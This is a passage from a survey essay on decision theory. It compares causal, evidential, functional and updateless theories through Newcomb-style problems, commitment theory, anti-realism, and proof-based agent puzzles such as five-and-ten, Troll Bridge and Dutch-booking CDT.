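We have reason to be cautious about intuitions concerning ideal agents. When we imagine the hitchhiker deciding whether to pay, we imagine someone who doesn't yet know what she will do and so can take both options seriously. Most of us are probably imagining a person like ourselves, but with more self-control and better at arithmetic. Our intuition that she would pay may be weak evidence about an agent who has already proved that she will.

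Better reasoning doesn't even guarantee a better result. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein describe, two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. A human plays against a UDT agent that can simulate her perfectly. She has heard that it is a powerful predictor, so she writes 9 and trusts it to respond sensibly. It foresees the 9 and writes 1. The human gets $9 and the agent gets $1 because only the agent can simulate its opponent.

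An agent with limited reasoning need not assign zero probability to any of her options. Soares and Fallenstein point out that someone can know the laws of logic and a program's source code without knowing what the program will output. If the hitchhiker thinks there is a 30% chance that her program will refuse, she can ask what is likely to happen if it does. Demski says that logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims one hasn't yet settled, makes this kind of reasoning possible. But he adds that so far it has produced only a conditional closer in spirit to EDT's, which agrees with FDT in some problems but not others.

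The agent's limits can also change what UDT recommends. Suppose that in counterfactual mugging, Omega replaces the coin with a digit of π that no human has computed, counting even as heads and odd as tails. The digit is odd, and Omega asks for $100. If an agent's prior gave even and odd a probability of one half each, she values the policy of paying at $4,950, as she did with the coin, so she pays. An agent who knew all of mathematics from the start was always certain that the digit was odd, so she values the policy at −$100 and refuses. Anyone who says that an ideal agent would pay must therefore say how much mathematics she knew when she formed her prior.

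## Are the rival theories answering the same question?

Critics who raise the Bomb problem against UDT are judging the act of taking Left when it contains a bomb. Defenders reply that agents with this policy almost never burn, which is a reason to favor the policy. If taking Left can be a bad act and still belong to a good policy, both sides may be right, and many of their arguments don't conflict.

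### Acts and procedures

Moral philosophers distinguish a criterion of rightness, which states what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, a method for choosing what to do. MacAskill explains the difference with chess. A player wins by checkmating her opponent's king, but she will play badly if she thinks only about checkmate. She does better with rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early. Similarly, an act utilitarian believes that the right act produces the most wellbeing, but she may produce more of it by being kind to her friends and almost never lying than by calculating. Someone who had never heard of utilitarianism could act rightly by its criterion all her life, and learning about it might even make her behave worse.

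MacAskill takes CDT and EDT to be criteria for evaluating acts. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are mostly asking which procedure would serve an agent best over her lifetime, and he finds it odd that they treat CDT, EDT and FDT as rivals.

But Yudkowsky and Soares intended FDT as a rival to CDT and EDT. They subtitled their paper "A New Theory of Instrumental Rationality" and compared the three directly. A theory about procedures can also imply a criterion for acts. Under the philosopher Brad Hooker's rule-consequentialism, for example, an act is right if it conforms to the set of rules with the best consequences, even if breaking the rules would do more good in that case. A commenter on MacAskill's essay defines FDT in much the same way, so that the right act in a given problem is whatever would be done by the kind of agent CDT would advise you to build for it.

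On this definition, FDT and CDT are both theories of which acts are right, and they conflict. FDT's defenders can then call two-boxing irrational, but they also have to answer Bomb. If they say instead that FDT only ranks procedures, Bomb is no longer a counterexample, but FDT also gives them no reason to call two-boxing irrational.

### Global CDT

MacAskill suggests that we can have both kinds of judgment without FDT. Under what he calls global expected utility theory, we assess acts, characters, rules and anything else separately, and the right one of each kind is whichever maximizes expected utility. Global CDT is the version that calculates expected utility as CDT does.

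In the prisoner's dilemma, global CDT implies that defecting is the right act, at least if the other player would put her winnings to bad use. It can also imply that the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates, if she faces many such dilemmas, if her record affects whether people give her the chance to cooperate, or if others can tell what sort of person she is. Like Parfit, MacAskill holds that a rational disposition can lead to an irrational act.

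He thinks global CDT can give us everything we want here. It explains why a causal theorist might admire people who keep their promises, but it values dispositions only for their effects, which change over time. Once the hitchhiker is in the city, the best disposition for her is to refuse to pay. And if an agent's twin already exists and can't detect any change in her, global CDT tells her both to defect and to be a defector.

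*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* raises a related problem about counterfactual mugging. Suppose an agent has never thought about such offers until Omega tells her that the coin fell tails. If she becomes disposed to pay only then, she loses $100 and gains nothing. A UDT agent doesn't need to have foreseen the offer, because she can work out afterwards which policy was best according to her prior.

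### Should the best policy prescribe the best acts?

Demski doesn't accept that these judgments can conflict. He thinks the best procedure should follow the best policy, and the best policy should prescribe the best acts. In his comments on MacAskill's essay, he says that carefully distinguishing the levels clarifies this argument but doesn't block it.

He also points out that if we can assess anything we like, we can assess the output that an algorithm gives for a particular input. Suppose the predictor in Bomb ran the agent's algorithm. Making the algorithm output "Left" would change the prediction as well as the act, so "Left" is the better output even by global CDT, although taking Left is still the wrong act. MacAskill can reply that an output differs from an act, just as a character does. But the difference is harder to see here, since the agent takes Left by producing that output.

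In *Coherent Care*, Demski (2026) argues against the reconciliation at greater length. He describes three stances a decision theorist can take. In the advice stance, she tells someone facing a choice what to do. In the design stance, she builds a decision procedure and sees how well it performs. In the naturalist stance, she tries to understand the agents we find in the world. An adviser needs to know only what the agent believes and wants and which acts are available to the agent. A designer also has to say how an agent with a given procedure would come to face the problem.

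Demski prefers the designer's version because it reveals when a problem gives an agent false beliefs. In the smoking lesion problem, the agent believes that smokers have the lesion much more often than abstainers. But if everyone in her community follows CDT, everyone smokes, and smoking is no sign of the lesion. Her belief is then false of people like her. Demski calls such a problem miscalibrated and thinks it unfair to mark an agent down for her choice in it.

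Lewis had argued against a requirement of this kind. He granted that a Newcomb problem can't arise for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge, but he thought decision theory should also guide people who are only partly rational. This view is natural for an adviser, who has to work with people's flaws, but less so for a designer, who would rather build an agent without them.

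To get from the design stance to UDT, Demski also has to assume that we should judge a procedure by its average result over the whole problem. He states this assumption openly, but a causal theorist will reject it when she is asked what to do in front of a full box. He also admits that UDT has a disadvantage, because its agents need a prior that the problem doesn't supply, whereas CDT and EDT agents can choose using only their present beliefs.

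His argument from the naturalist stance depends less on averages. Real agents make many decisions that serve common purposes, so Demski thinks good advice shouldn't make those decisions work against each other. Advice fails one test he suggests if some other procedure would be better from the standpoint of every decision the agent faces. Advice that leads both the guard and the inmate to defect fails this test, because mutual cooperation would raise the guard's payoff from 0 to 4 and the inmate's from −1 to 3.

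The same test doesn't require anyone to pay in counterfactual mugging, since an agent who has seen tails is $100 better off if she refuses. Demski allows for refusal because an agent may care only about the real world, and learning how the coin landed then tells her something about what she values. For her, refusing may be both the best act and the best policy, while an agent who cares about both outcomes of the toss should pay. He has not worked out the details, but if he is right, the two agents can disagree about paying without either being irrational.

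### Which algorithm should one build into an AI?

Some people who find CDT plausible as an account of rational acts would still not build an AI system that always follows it. This is consistent, because building a system is itself an act that CDT can assess. Suppose engineers expect their system to face Newcomb's problem, with a predictor who will examine the finished code. Building a one-boxer will very probably cause the predictor to fill the opaque box, so CDT, EDT and UDT all recommend it. People can therefore agree about what to build even if they disagree about whether the system's act will be rational.

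CDT and UDT engineers won't always agree about which machine to build, so the original disagreement recurs at the design stage. Suppose the predictor made her forecast a year before the engineers started work. A CDT engineer will treat the contents of the box as fixed and build a two-boxer. A UDT engineer will build a one-boxer if she thinks the forecast depended on the output of her own decision procedure.

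Bentham's Bulldog says that decision theories are about which decisions are sensible, not which dispositions to have or how to program an AI. A reader retorts that he is trying to win by definition. The definition makes Bomb relevant, but it can't show that the design question is unimportant or that its answer has no bearing on which acts are sensible. Some supporters of FDT think the two questions are the same, because a good decision should be good whether a brain or a computer makes it, just as a correct sum is correct on paper or on a calculator. That is a good reason to apply one standard to people and machines, but it doesn't show that choosing a machine's code is the same decision as the choice the machine then makes.

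MacAskill expects the best design for an agent to be much messier than any of the standard theories, and to depend on the world and on the agent's computing power. Cole Wyeth's *What makes a theory of intelligence useful?* separates these issues into three theories. "Action theory" is about the best act, "policy theory" is about the best policy when the environment may be able to read it, and "agent theory" is about the best way to build an agent physically. A program that is best on one computer may not run on another. Wyeth is fairly convinced that FDT is correct within its domain, but he thinks it outperforms CDT only in a narrow range of problems, unless the agents are simple programs that someone can copy perfectly.

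### Commitment theory

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, a post from July 2026, accepts that UDT's supporters have been answering a different question and gives their work a new name. It first considers a blackmailer who would threaten someone only if he predicted that she would pay. Causal theorists agree that she should, if she can, commit beforehand to refusing. She can't foresee every situation of this kind, so the post recommends a "great commitment" to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to.

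Someone who has made this commitment pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker and takes Left in Bomb*, as FDT recommends. She doesn't have to believe these acts are rational, since she does them out of loyalty to her past self, much as a person gets up early because she told herself the night before that she would. She can use decision theory to judge which choices are rational, and commitment theory to work out how to make her future self choose irrationally when that would help.

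A causal theorist may find this easier to accept than FDT, but CDT gives her reason to make the commitment only for predictors who examine her afterwards, as with "Son of CDT". The post replies that this limit hardly matters to human beings, because nobody has been predicting them accurately enough. That is probably true, but it doesn't help with thought experiments in which somebody has already made an accurate prediction.

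It is also uncertain whether a person can make such a commitment. The author thinks it is possible, but says that whether anyone would keep it when facing a live bomb is a question for psychology. If someone sincerely makes the commitment on Monday but takes Right on Friday, they were never bound in the way a good predictor would have rewarded.

Wei Dai objects that the proposal gives up the word "rational" too soon. He would prefer a theory on which we should always do what is rational, and doesn't want to abandon that aim until someone has ruled it out. The author answers that rationality might have two parts, one concerned with decisions and the other with commitments. He also says that commitment theory is meant to let people agree about smaller claims before they argue about deeper ones, and that it isn't his final view. He argues elsewhere in the same series, *Decision theory and metaphysics*,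 that the full updateless theory doesn't make sense without metaphysical commitments.

If commitment theory and FDT recommend the same acts, no experiment that records acts and payoffs can distinguish them, but intuitions about rationality might. The intuition that taking Left in Bomb* is irrational counts against FDT but not against commitment theory, which also implies that taking Left is irrational.

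UDT and commitment theory also differ about people who never made the commitment. Suppose Omega asks for $100 from someone who has never considered binding herself to anything. According to UDT, she should pay, because paying is still the best policy by her prior. According to commitment theory, she has no past promise to keep, so she should follow ordinary decision theory and refuse. She could commit herself on the spot, but by then it would only cost her money. The theories disagree about whether the reason to pay comes from the promise or from the policy. Watching what she does can't settle that, but their conflicting advice shows that they aren't the same theory.

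### Is there a fact about which theory is correct?

Anti-realists about decision theory think there is no fact about which theory is correct. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* argues for this by examining what it means to call one theory better than another. In everyday life, it works well enough to say that a better theory recommends choices that lead to better outcomes for the agent. But a physical agent will do whatever its programming and the laws of physics dictate, so to compare its options we have to imagine something being different, and there are several ways to do that.

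The essay lists eight. Four of them are enough to show the problem if we use the payoffs and probabilities given earlier for Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion:

| What we compare | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Choices made by a miracle that overrides the agent's programming at the last moment | two-boxing wins by $1,000 | smoking wins by $1,000 |
| People who in fact make each choice | one-boxing wins by $979,000 | abstaining wins by $783,000 |
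| Agents whose programming a miracle changed at the start | one-boxing wins by $979,000 | smoking wins by $1,000 |
| Agents whose programmers gave them different code | one-boxing wins by $979,000 | smoking wins by $1,000 |

The first row matches CDT, the second matches EDT, and the last two match FDT. In the last two rows, the change comes before the predictor examines the agent and doesn't affect who has the lesion. To distinguish between those two rows, we would need a stranger case, such as a demon who punishes programmers for the code they write.

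The essay argues that our ordinary idea of a choice doesn't pick out one row. It gives the example of a man who has fallen from the Empire State Building and is passing the fifth floor. "Floating Decision Theory" advises him to float gently to the ground. He would be better off floating, but that doesn't make it a good theory, because he can't choose to float. Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor is less absurd but has a similar difficulty. We have to treat the agent as free to take one box or two, while assuming that she can't take a number the predictor didn't foresee.

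A reader objects that if someone really had the option of floating, he should take it, and that a decision theory shouldn't be faulted for the options it is given. This is a fair defense of a theory that takes the list of options as given. But CDT and FDT also disagree about what would happen under each option, which the list doesn't specify.

According to the anti-realist, once we have said exactly what we want to compare, the answer follows from the definition, and we only have to decide which comparison suits our purpose. Someone writing an AI's code might want the comparison in the last row, while someone deciding what to do now might want another. The essay likens this to choosing between formal models of computation, such as Turing machines and finite automata, where nobody asks which model is the true one.

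There is still a lot to discover about models of computation, though. For example, a Turing machine can check whether an arbitrarily long string of brackets is balanced, but a finite automaton can't. Another reader expects decision theories to fall into a similar partial order, with some simply better than others for an agent that can carry them out. An anti-realist can accept theorems that rank decision theories this way, but she will ask what measure makes one theory better than another.

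A different reader compares decision theory to the study of materials before modern chemistry. Metalworkers, cooks and alchemists each had concepts that worked for their own purposes, and they might have concluded that no general account was best. Modern chemistry then turned out to be far more accurate and useful than any of their accounts. Decision theory has already produced probability theory and the idea of a Nash equilibrium, and this reader thinks more such discoveries are likely. Someone else replies that the comparison works only if the aim is to build useful agents or make good predictions. Chemists could test their theories by experiment, but people who argue over Newcomb's problem often seem to be arguing about what is rational in itself, which no experiment can test.

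A realist can also deny that the original question has no answer just because it can be split into several precise ones. Many people want a theory that never tells an agent to do something certain to make things worse, and that also tells the agent to keep following it. CDT fails the second requirement in some cases, and UDT fails the first in Bomb. An anti-realist may compare this to Arrow's theorem, which proves that no method of ranking three or more candidates from voters' rankings satisfies a short list of attractive conditions. On this view, "the correct decision theory" may also describe a combination of features that doesn't exist. The realist can reply that she was wrong to expect both features, and give one up. Similarly, people who discover that they can't always both maximize happiness and avoid torture don't usually conclude that no act is ethical.

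The essay claims only to make a strong initial case, and that seems right. The table shows that "better outcomes" isn't enough by itself to choose a theory. It leaves open whether some other criterion could be, but realists still have to say what that criterion is.

### What would refute a theory?

If UDT is a criterion of rightness for acts, one case in which a plainly irrational act meets that criterion is enough to refute it. Bomb is such a case if we can trust our judgment about it. Pointing out that UDT agents end up richer is no defense of the theory unless acts are right because the policies that produce them are right.

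If UDT is a design for agents, Bomb hardly matters, since being ready to take Left barely lowers an agent's expected utility. Poor results in situations the agent is likely to face would matter much more. In Dai's mixed population, for example, UDT agents do worse than CDT agents. That result counts against using UDT in that population, but not against using it elsewhere.

Commitment theory would fail if people could not keep such a commitment, or if keeping it usually left them worse off. Both are partly empirical questions. An anti-realist would say that we can refute only a definite claim about a theory, such as the claim that its followers earn the most in a certain class of problems. Even if that claim is false, the theory may still be useful for something else.

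On Demski's view, evidence about policies would also be evidence about acts, and vice versa. If the best policy must prescribe the best acts, then the $979,000 that a two-boxing design loses is a reason to think that two-boxing is irrational. Likewise, anyone who is certain that an agent shouldn't burn to death to save $100 has a reason to reject the policy that requires her to.

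## What can a mathematical proof refute?

A decision theory has to be stated precisely before anyone can prove that it fails. Researchers have written several versions of UDT as algorithms and proved that some of them go wrong. Such a proof establishes what an algorithm does, or what it can derive. To conclude that the algorithm is bad, we also need a normative premise about what it should have done, and we can't get that premise from mathematics. Nobody would dispute the premise in some of the results below, but in others it is close to what CDT and UDT disagree about.

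### Choosing by proof

Most of these algorithms rely on Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard list of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so PA can prove facts about what a program will output and about what PA itself can prove.

This section relies mostly on two theorems about PA. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if PA is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. For Löb's theorem, take any statement S, and suppose that PA proves "if PA proves S, then S is true". The theorem states that PA then proves S. PA can therefore prove the conditional only for statements that it can prove anyway. This is surprising because we expect whatever PA proves to be true.

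Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, describe a simple proof-based form of UDT. The agent has a description of its environment and of its own code. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome and each act, it checks whether PA proves "if I do this act, I get this outcome", and it performs the first act for which PA proves this.

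In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the outcomes are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The agent finds no proof that either act brings 3, because its twin always does the same as it does. It then finds a proof that cooperating brings 2, so it cooperates. It doesn't have to search the environment for copies of itself, because any proof about the outcome already takes them into account. (The agent needs an imaginary device, a halting oracle, that reveals whether a proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein intend the algorithm as a definition of a good choice, not as a practical program.)

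In Peano arithmetic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false. So if an agent takes the bus instead of walking, "if it walks, it wins a million dollars" and "if it walks, it dies" are both true. Proofs of such statements are valid, but they are useless for comparing taking the bus with walking.

### The five-and-ten problem

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) studies an agent that can take $5 or $10 and gets whatever it takes. For each act, the agent tries the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one for which PA proves "if I perform this act, I get this payoff". It then performs the act with the higher recorded payoff.

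Suppose that it tries $5 first for the act of taking $5, and $0 first for the act of taking $10. We can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves that the agent won't take the $10.
2. Then PA also proves "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0", because the first half is false.
3. The agent tries $0 first, so it records $0 for taking the $10. It records $5 for taking the $5.
4. It compares $5 with $0 and takes the $5.

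So if PA proves that the agent won't take the $10, then it won't. PA can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent won't take the $10. The supposition in step 1 is therefore true, and the agent takes the $5 because of a proof whose conclusion is true only because the agent acts on it.

The third step requires information about the order of the search. Without it, PA could show that a spurious proof exists but not that the agent would find it before the genuine one. Benson-Tilsen concludes that this kind of self-knowledge is dangerous for an agent that chooses by proof.

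Nesov suggested a repair called "playing chicken with the universe". Before the agent compares payoffs, it checks whether PA proves that it won't perform some act. If it finds such a proof, it performs that act at once. If PA proves only truths, the agent never finds such a proof, because acting on it would make the proved statement false. The supposition in step 1 then fails, and the agent finds the genuine proofs and takes the $10.

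In Benson-Tilsen's model, the agent gets the same protection by trying the highest possible payoff first for every act. If PA ruled out some act, the agent would record the highest payoff for it, and would then perform either that act or another one that PA had ruled out. Benson-Tilsen proves that if the agent starts with a lower payoff for even one act, it misses the best act for some assignment of payoffs.

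This theorem covers agents with a halting oracle and finitely many acts, in a universe where the payoff depends only on the act and PA can prove what the payoff is. Followers of CDT, EDT and UDT all accept its normative premise, that $10 is better than $5, so the refutation doesn't rest on a value judgement they dispute. But it refutes only particular search orders, none of which UDT prescribes. Benson-Tilsen also points out that the agent could easily avoid the problem by asking what the universe would pay some other program that took the $10. However, an agent that reasoned only in this way couldn't use logic to recognise its own copies, which is much of the point of UDT.

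Playing chicken has its own drawbacks. The agent deliberately prevents itself from knowing what it will do, and it might delete the clause if it could rewrite its own code. The clause also blocks only formal proofs of the choice, and there are other ways to learn it. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent that pictures the number it is about to choose, so that a brain scan can reveal the choice.

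The repair also doesn't provide a general account of logical counterfactuals. Soares and Fallenstein apply their algorithm to another program, which always picks Low. High would bring 3, Med 2 and Low 1. PA proves that the program doesn't pick Med, so it also proves "if the program picks Med, it gets 3". If the algorithm considers Med before High, it will report that Med was the best choice. An agent can use the algorithm to reason safely about itself, but not to work out reliably what another program should have done.

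### Do shorter proofs give the right counterfactuals?

The spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem first establishes what the agent will do and then relies on the alternative being false. A direct proof would skip that step and derive from the universe's code that taking $10 brings $10. This difference suggests that proof length could help tell the two apart. Scott Garrabrant conjectured that if "X implies Y" has a much shorter proof than "X implies not-Y", then Y is a genuine counterfactual consequence of X.

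*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* refutes the conjecture with two short programs:

- **The universe** pays 5 for action 2. For action 1, it pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't.
- **The agent** takes action 1 if PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 10". Otherwise, it takes action 2.

Almost all mathematicians believe that PA is consistent, so action 1 would apparently get the agent 10. But PA can't prove its own consistency, so the agent can't prove this. It therefore takes action 2 and gets 5.

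PA nevertheless proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0. The argument is:

1. Suppose that the agent takes action 1 and doesn't get 0. Call this supposition H.
2. PA must then be consistent, because otherwise action 1 would pay 0.
3. According to its code, the agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that action 1 brings 10. PA can confirm that this proof exists, so PA also proves that the agent takes action 1.
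4. If PA is consistent and proves both of these things, it can't also prove that action 1 brings 0. It therefore can't refute H, so adding H to PA as a new axiom wouldn't create a contradiction.
5. PA with H added can follow steps 1 to 4, so it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that.
6. H therefore contradicts PA, which means that PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0".

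PA doesn't prove the opposite implication at all. The conjecture then implies that if the agent had taken action 1, it would have got 0, and even that PA would have been inconsistent.

The counterexample still works if the agent checks only proofs up to some length n. PA then proves both implications, which answers a defender who might object that it is unfair to compare a proof with one that doesn't exist. Every proof of the correct implication is longer than n, while the length of the incorrect one's proof grows only with the logarithm of n. If n rises from a thousand to a million, the lower bound on the correct proof's length grows a thousandfold, while the incorrect proof becomes only about twice as long.

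Every step of this argument except the last is mathematical. The programs refute the conjecture only if "the agent would have got 0" is not a genuine counterfactual consequence, and no theorem establishes that. The essay relies on intuition here, and adds that even someone unsure whether the agent would have got 0 or 10 should be surprised by a method that is certain of 0.

He also gives a reason to trust the intuition. Step 3 involves reasoning backwards, from the agent's action to the proof search that caused it. Causal counterfactuals rule this out, because they change only the act's effects. This is a good reason, but it assumes that logical counterfactuals should resemble causal ones in this way. Few people would agree, but a defender could consistently accept that the agent's choice of action 1 would have made arithmetic inconsistent, just as a defender of UDT can accept an unwelcome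 verdict about Bomb.

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to save the idea by adding premises. Suppose we take "PA is consistent" and "the agent takes action 1" as axioms. They contradict PA, so everything follows from them, but some statements have shorter proofs than others. We can read off from the universe's code that the agent gets 10, whereas the proof that it gets 0 needs Gödel's theorem. The shorter proof now gives the answer most people want.

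This version also fits how mathematicians reason about falsehoods. They could say a lot about what mathematics would be like if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, presumably because its proof is so long that a contradiction would take a long time to appear. But the revised conjecture also has a counterexample. Even if it didn't, someone would have had to decide to hold PA's consistency fixed and let the agent's action vary, and that decision provides much of the information that an account of logical counterfactuals is supposed to supply.

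### Troll Bridge

Playing chicken prevents the agent's mistake in the five-and-ten problem, but it causes trouble in Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which presents results he credits mainly to Sam Eisenstat.

An agent wants to cross a bridge. Crossing safely is worth 10 and staying put is worth 0. A troll will blow up the bridge, at a cost of 10, if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", which in the simplest version means that PA is inconsistent. The agent performs whichever act has the highest payoff it can prove, and it stays put if there is a tie. The following reasoning takes place within PA:

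1. Suppose PA proves that crossing brings −10, and suppose that the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent would cross only if PA had also proved that crossing brings 10 or 0.
3. PA has then proved two different payoffs for an act that the agent performs, so PA is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does bring −10.

So if PA proves that crossing brings −10, then crossing does bring −10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing brings −10, so the agent does not cross.

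Demski objects to this agent's certainty that the bridge would have exploded. He doesn't blame the agent for staying put. It acts only on proofs, and it can't prove that the bridge is safe, because that would require proving that PA is consistent.

In a second version, the mistake has worse consequences. The agent now chooses the act with the highest expected utility conditional on performing it, as an EDT agent does. It gives probability zero to anything it can refute. To avoid undefined conditional probabilities, it follows a version of the chicken rule and crosses if it ever gives crossing a probability of zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this rule.

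Suppose the agent thought there was a 1% chance that, if it crossed, this would be the reason. Crossing would then be worth

0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−10) = 9.8,

so it should cross. But the same kind of argument lets the agent prove that crossing brings −10, so it never weighs the risk. It would still refuse if the explosion cost only a millionth of a unit.

Experience doesn't help an agent that takes proofs seriously. Demski describes a learner that uses logical induction and sometimes explores at random. It may cross many times, earning 10 each time, until it discovers the proof and stops. A simple learning program that ignores proofs may also avoid the bridge if the troll punishes random exploration. But if it starts out expecting crossing to go well, it will keep crossing, and the results will confirm its expectation. Demski therefore doesn't count this program's avoidance as a real case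 of the problem, in which the agent refuses to cross whatever it believed at the start.

Demski compares the bridge to the smoking lesion. In both cases, an agent avoids an act because the act would be a sign of something wrong with the agent. One reader replies that the agent's reasoning sounds sane, because if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and it could do that only if its logic were inconsistent. Demski answers that a chess player should work out what a move leads to before rejecting it. If she assumes that only a bad player would make the move, and so expects to play badly afterwards, she may reject a winning move for no reason except that she rejects it.

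Another reader points out that the proof depends on what the agent does in a tie. Demski responds by adapting the troll to each agent so that it punishes that agent's default. The proof still works, but the troll then looks more like a predictor that singles out one kind of agent.

The result applies to agents that treat a possible act as new information, respect the proofs they find, and use something like the chicken rule. It is a problem for EDT and proof-based UDT, but not for every theory that ranks policies by the prior. Its normative premise, that a small risk shouldn't stop the probabilistic agent from crossing, is much less controversial than one-boxing. Still, Demski allows that the problem might be too hard, and that we may have to accept agents that fail it. He doesn't recommend dropping the chicken rule, because that would bring back spurious proofs like the one in the five-and-ten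 problem, which are much more common than trolls.

Probabilities do remove some other obstacles. Löb's theorem had caused serious difficulties for agents that must prove their actions meet some standard. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), which studies when agents will preserve their own properties over time, sketches positive results for several versions of UDT that maximise expected utility instead of relying on such proofs.

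### When more computing power hurts

An agent can also fail because it knows too much about its predictor. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* discusses Gary Drescher's Agent Simulates Predictor problem, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The agent can run the predictor's entire program, but the predictor can only reason about the agent's program in general terms.

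Suppose the agent simulates the predictor before it chooses. It then knows the prediction, and so whether box B is full. It treats the contents of B as fixed when it considers taking one box, so taking both looks better by $1,000. The predictor can foresee that such an agent will take both boxes, so it leaves B empty, and the agent gets $1,000. If the agent had been too weak to simulate the predictor, it might have taken one box and found $1,000,000.

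A causal theorist sees nothing wrong with the stronger agent's choice, and we would need the argument from riches to change her mind. But someone who designed the agent to follow UDT can't defend the choice as she does, because UDT requires the agent to follow the policy that was best before it learned the forecast, and it didn't. So the case counts against this way of implementing UDT, even for people who accept the theory. It shows that an agent that doesn't update on its observations can still go wrong by updating on the results of its own computations.

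A correct account of logical counterfactuals wouldn't fix this alone. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* assumes that the agent already has one and returns to counterfactual mugging with a digit of π. Once the agent has worked out that the digit is odd, a correct counterfactual still implies that it would lose $100 by paying.

The essay proposes that the agent treat the case as one in a long sequence, each using the next digit of π, and follow whichever strategy on a fixed list has the best average payoff so far. The agent's average payoff then approaches that of the best strategy on the list, to within a margin chosen in advance. The proof assumes that the averages converge and that the effects of early mistakes eventually disappear.

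However, the result depends on which sequence the agent considers. If the sequence contains every digit, paying earns an average of about $4,950. If it contains only the odd digits, on which Omega asks for money, paying loses $100 every time. The agent faces the same request in both sequences, and the theorem doesn't determine which one it should use, a choice much like that of a prior.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) takes another approach by developing a theory of rational choice that does not assume an ideal agent can carry out every relevant computation.

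### A problem that no agent can always solve

The results so far concern particular algorithms, but Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, proves a result about every agent in a very broad class. He separates the part of an agent that forms beliefs from the part that decides. The belief-forming part estimates the reward of each option by ordinary conditional expectation. A decision is counterfactually bad if, by these estimates, some other option has a higher expected reward.

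Hoang imagines an agent that must choose one of n closed boxes. A predictor, Omega, has the same data and prior as the agent, so it can calculate the probability the agent assigns to choosing each box. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is no greater than 1/n. Omega puts a reward of 1 in the first box whose probability is that low and leaves the others empty.

With three boxes, suppose the agent thinks it will choose the first with probability 0.5, the second with probability 0.3 and the third with probability 0.2. Omega puts the reward in the first box whose probability is at most a third, which is the second box. The agent can work this out, so it knows that choosing any other box would be a mistake, and it estimates a 70% chance that it will do so. With n boxes, the chance of a mistake is at least 1 − 1/n, so with a hundred boxes it is at least 99%.

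Hoang's proof makes these assumptions:

- The agent compares options by conditional expectation, without adding causal or logical interventions.
- It doesn't know for certain what it will choose, and gives every option some probability above zero.
- It is certain that Omega knows its data and its prior. (Being almost certain is enough for nearly the same result.)
- The rewards can depend on how likely the agent thinks each choice is.

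The proof depends on the last assumption. It doesn't apply to AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learning agent, because AIXI's environment can't respond to the agent's uncertainty about its own choice. Hoang replies that real agents are part of the world, so something else in the world might study them and exploit what it finds.

The theorem refutes the claim that some decision procedure always leads to the act that looks best by the agent's own conditional expectations. It doesn't show that every procedure is equally bad, or that any one theory is wrong. If the agent's beliefs about its own choices are accurate, its expected reward is the probability that it chooses the box with the reward, which is at most 1/n. It can reach 1/n by choosing every box with equal probability. An agent that ranks policies can therefore have a best policy in this game, even though it can identify a better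 act almost every time it plays.

The result counts against a theory only if we add the normative premise that a good theory must never leave an agent in that position. Hoang rejects this premise. He thinks a decision procedure should satisfy his condition often, and admits that it is still unclear what else to expect of a good one. Yudkowsky and Soares could also call the game unfair, because its payoffs depend on what the agent believes as well as on what it does.

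### Losing money for certain

A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone would accept one by one, although together they are sure to lose her money. Philosophers have long used Dutch books to argue that a rational person's degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability, and more recently to argue against causal decision theory (CDT).

Demski's *Dutch-Booking CDT* starts from Death in Damascus, in which Death has predicted which of two cities the agent will be in. A CDT agent is equally likely to choose either city. While she is deciding, she treats Death's location as independent of her choice and thinks she has a 50% chance of survival. Once she has chosen a city, she expects Death to be there.

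A bookmaker can exploit this change. As part of her decision, he lets her pay 1 for a bet that returns 3 if she survives. Its causal expected value is 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so she accepts. Right after she decides, he offers her 0.5 if she agrees to pay him 3 should she survive. She now thinks she has no chance of surviving, so she accepts again. The two payments of 3 cancel out if she survives, and neither is made if she doesn't, so she loses 0.5 either way.

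Demski concludes that an agent's counterfactual expectations should equal her conditional expectations. He uses "CDT" to mean any theory that evaluates acts with counterfactuals, so the argument also applies to an FDT agent whose logical counterfactuals disagree with her conditional probabilities.

However, the bookmaker can profit only from acts that the agent might perform, and the less likely the act, the less he can win. Suppose a CDT agent is certain that she will take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Her causal and conditional expectations differ only about one-boxing, to which she gives probability zero, so the bookmaker gets nothing from her.

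A commenter raises a different objection, that a large enough bet would change the decision the bookmaker is trying to exploit. The agent in the cosmic ray example would probably perform the act only if she were damaged. A large bet on the act would give her a good reason to perform it, so it would no longer be a sign of damage. Demski answers that the bets can be tiny. In his revised example, the agent loses only 0.9 millionths of a unit, but she is still certain to lose it.

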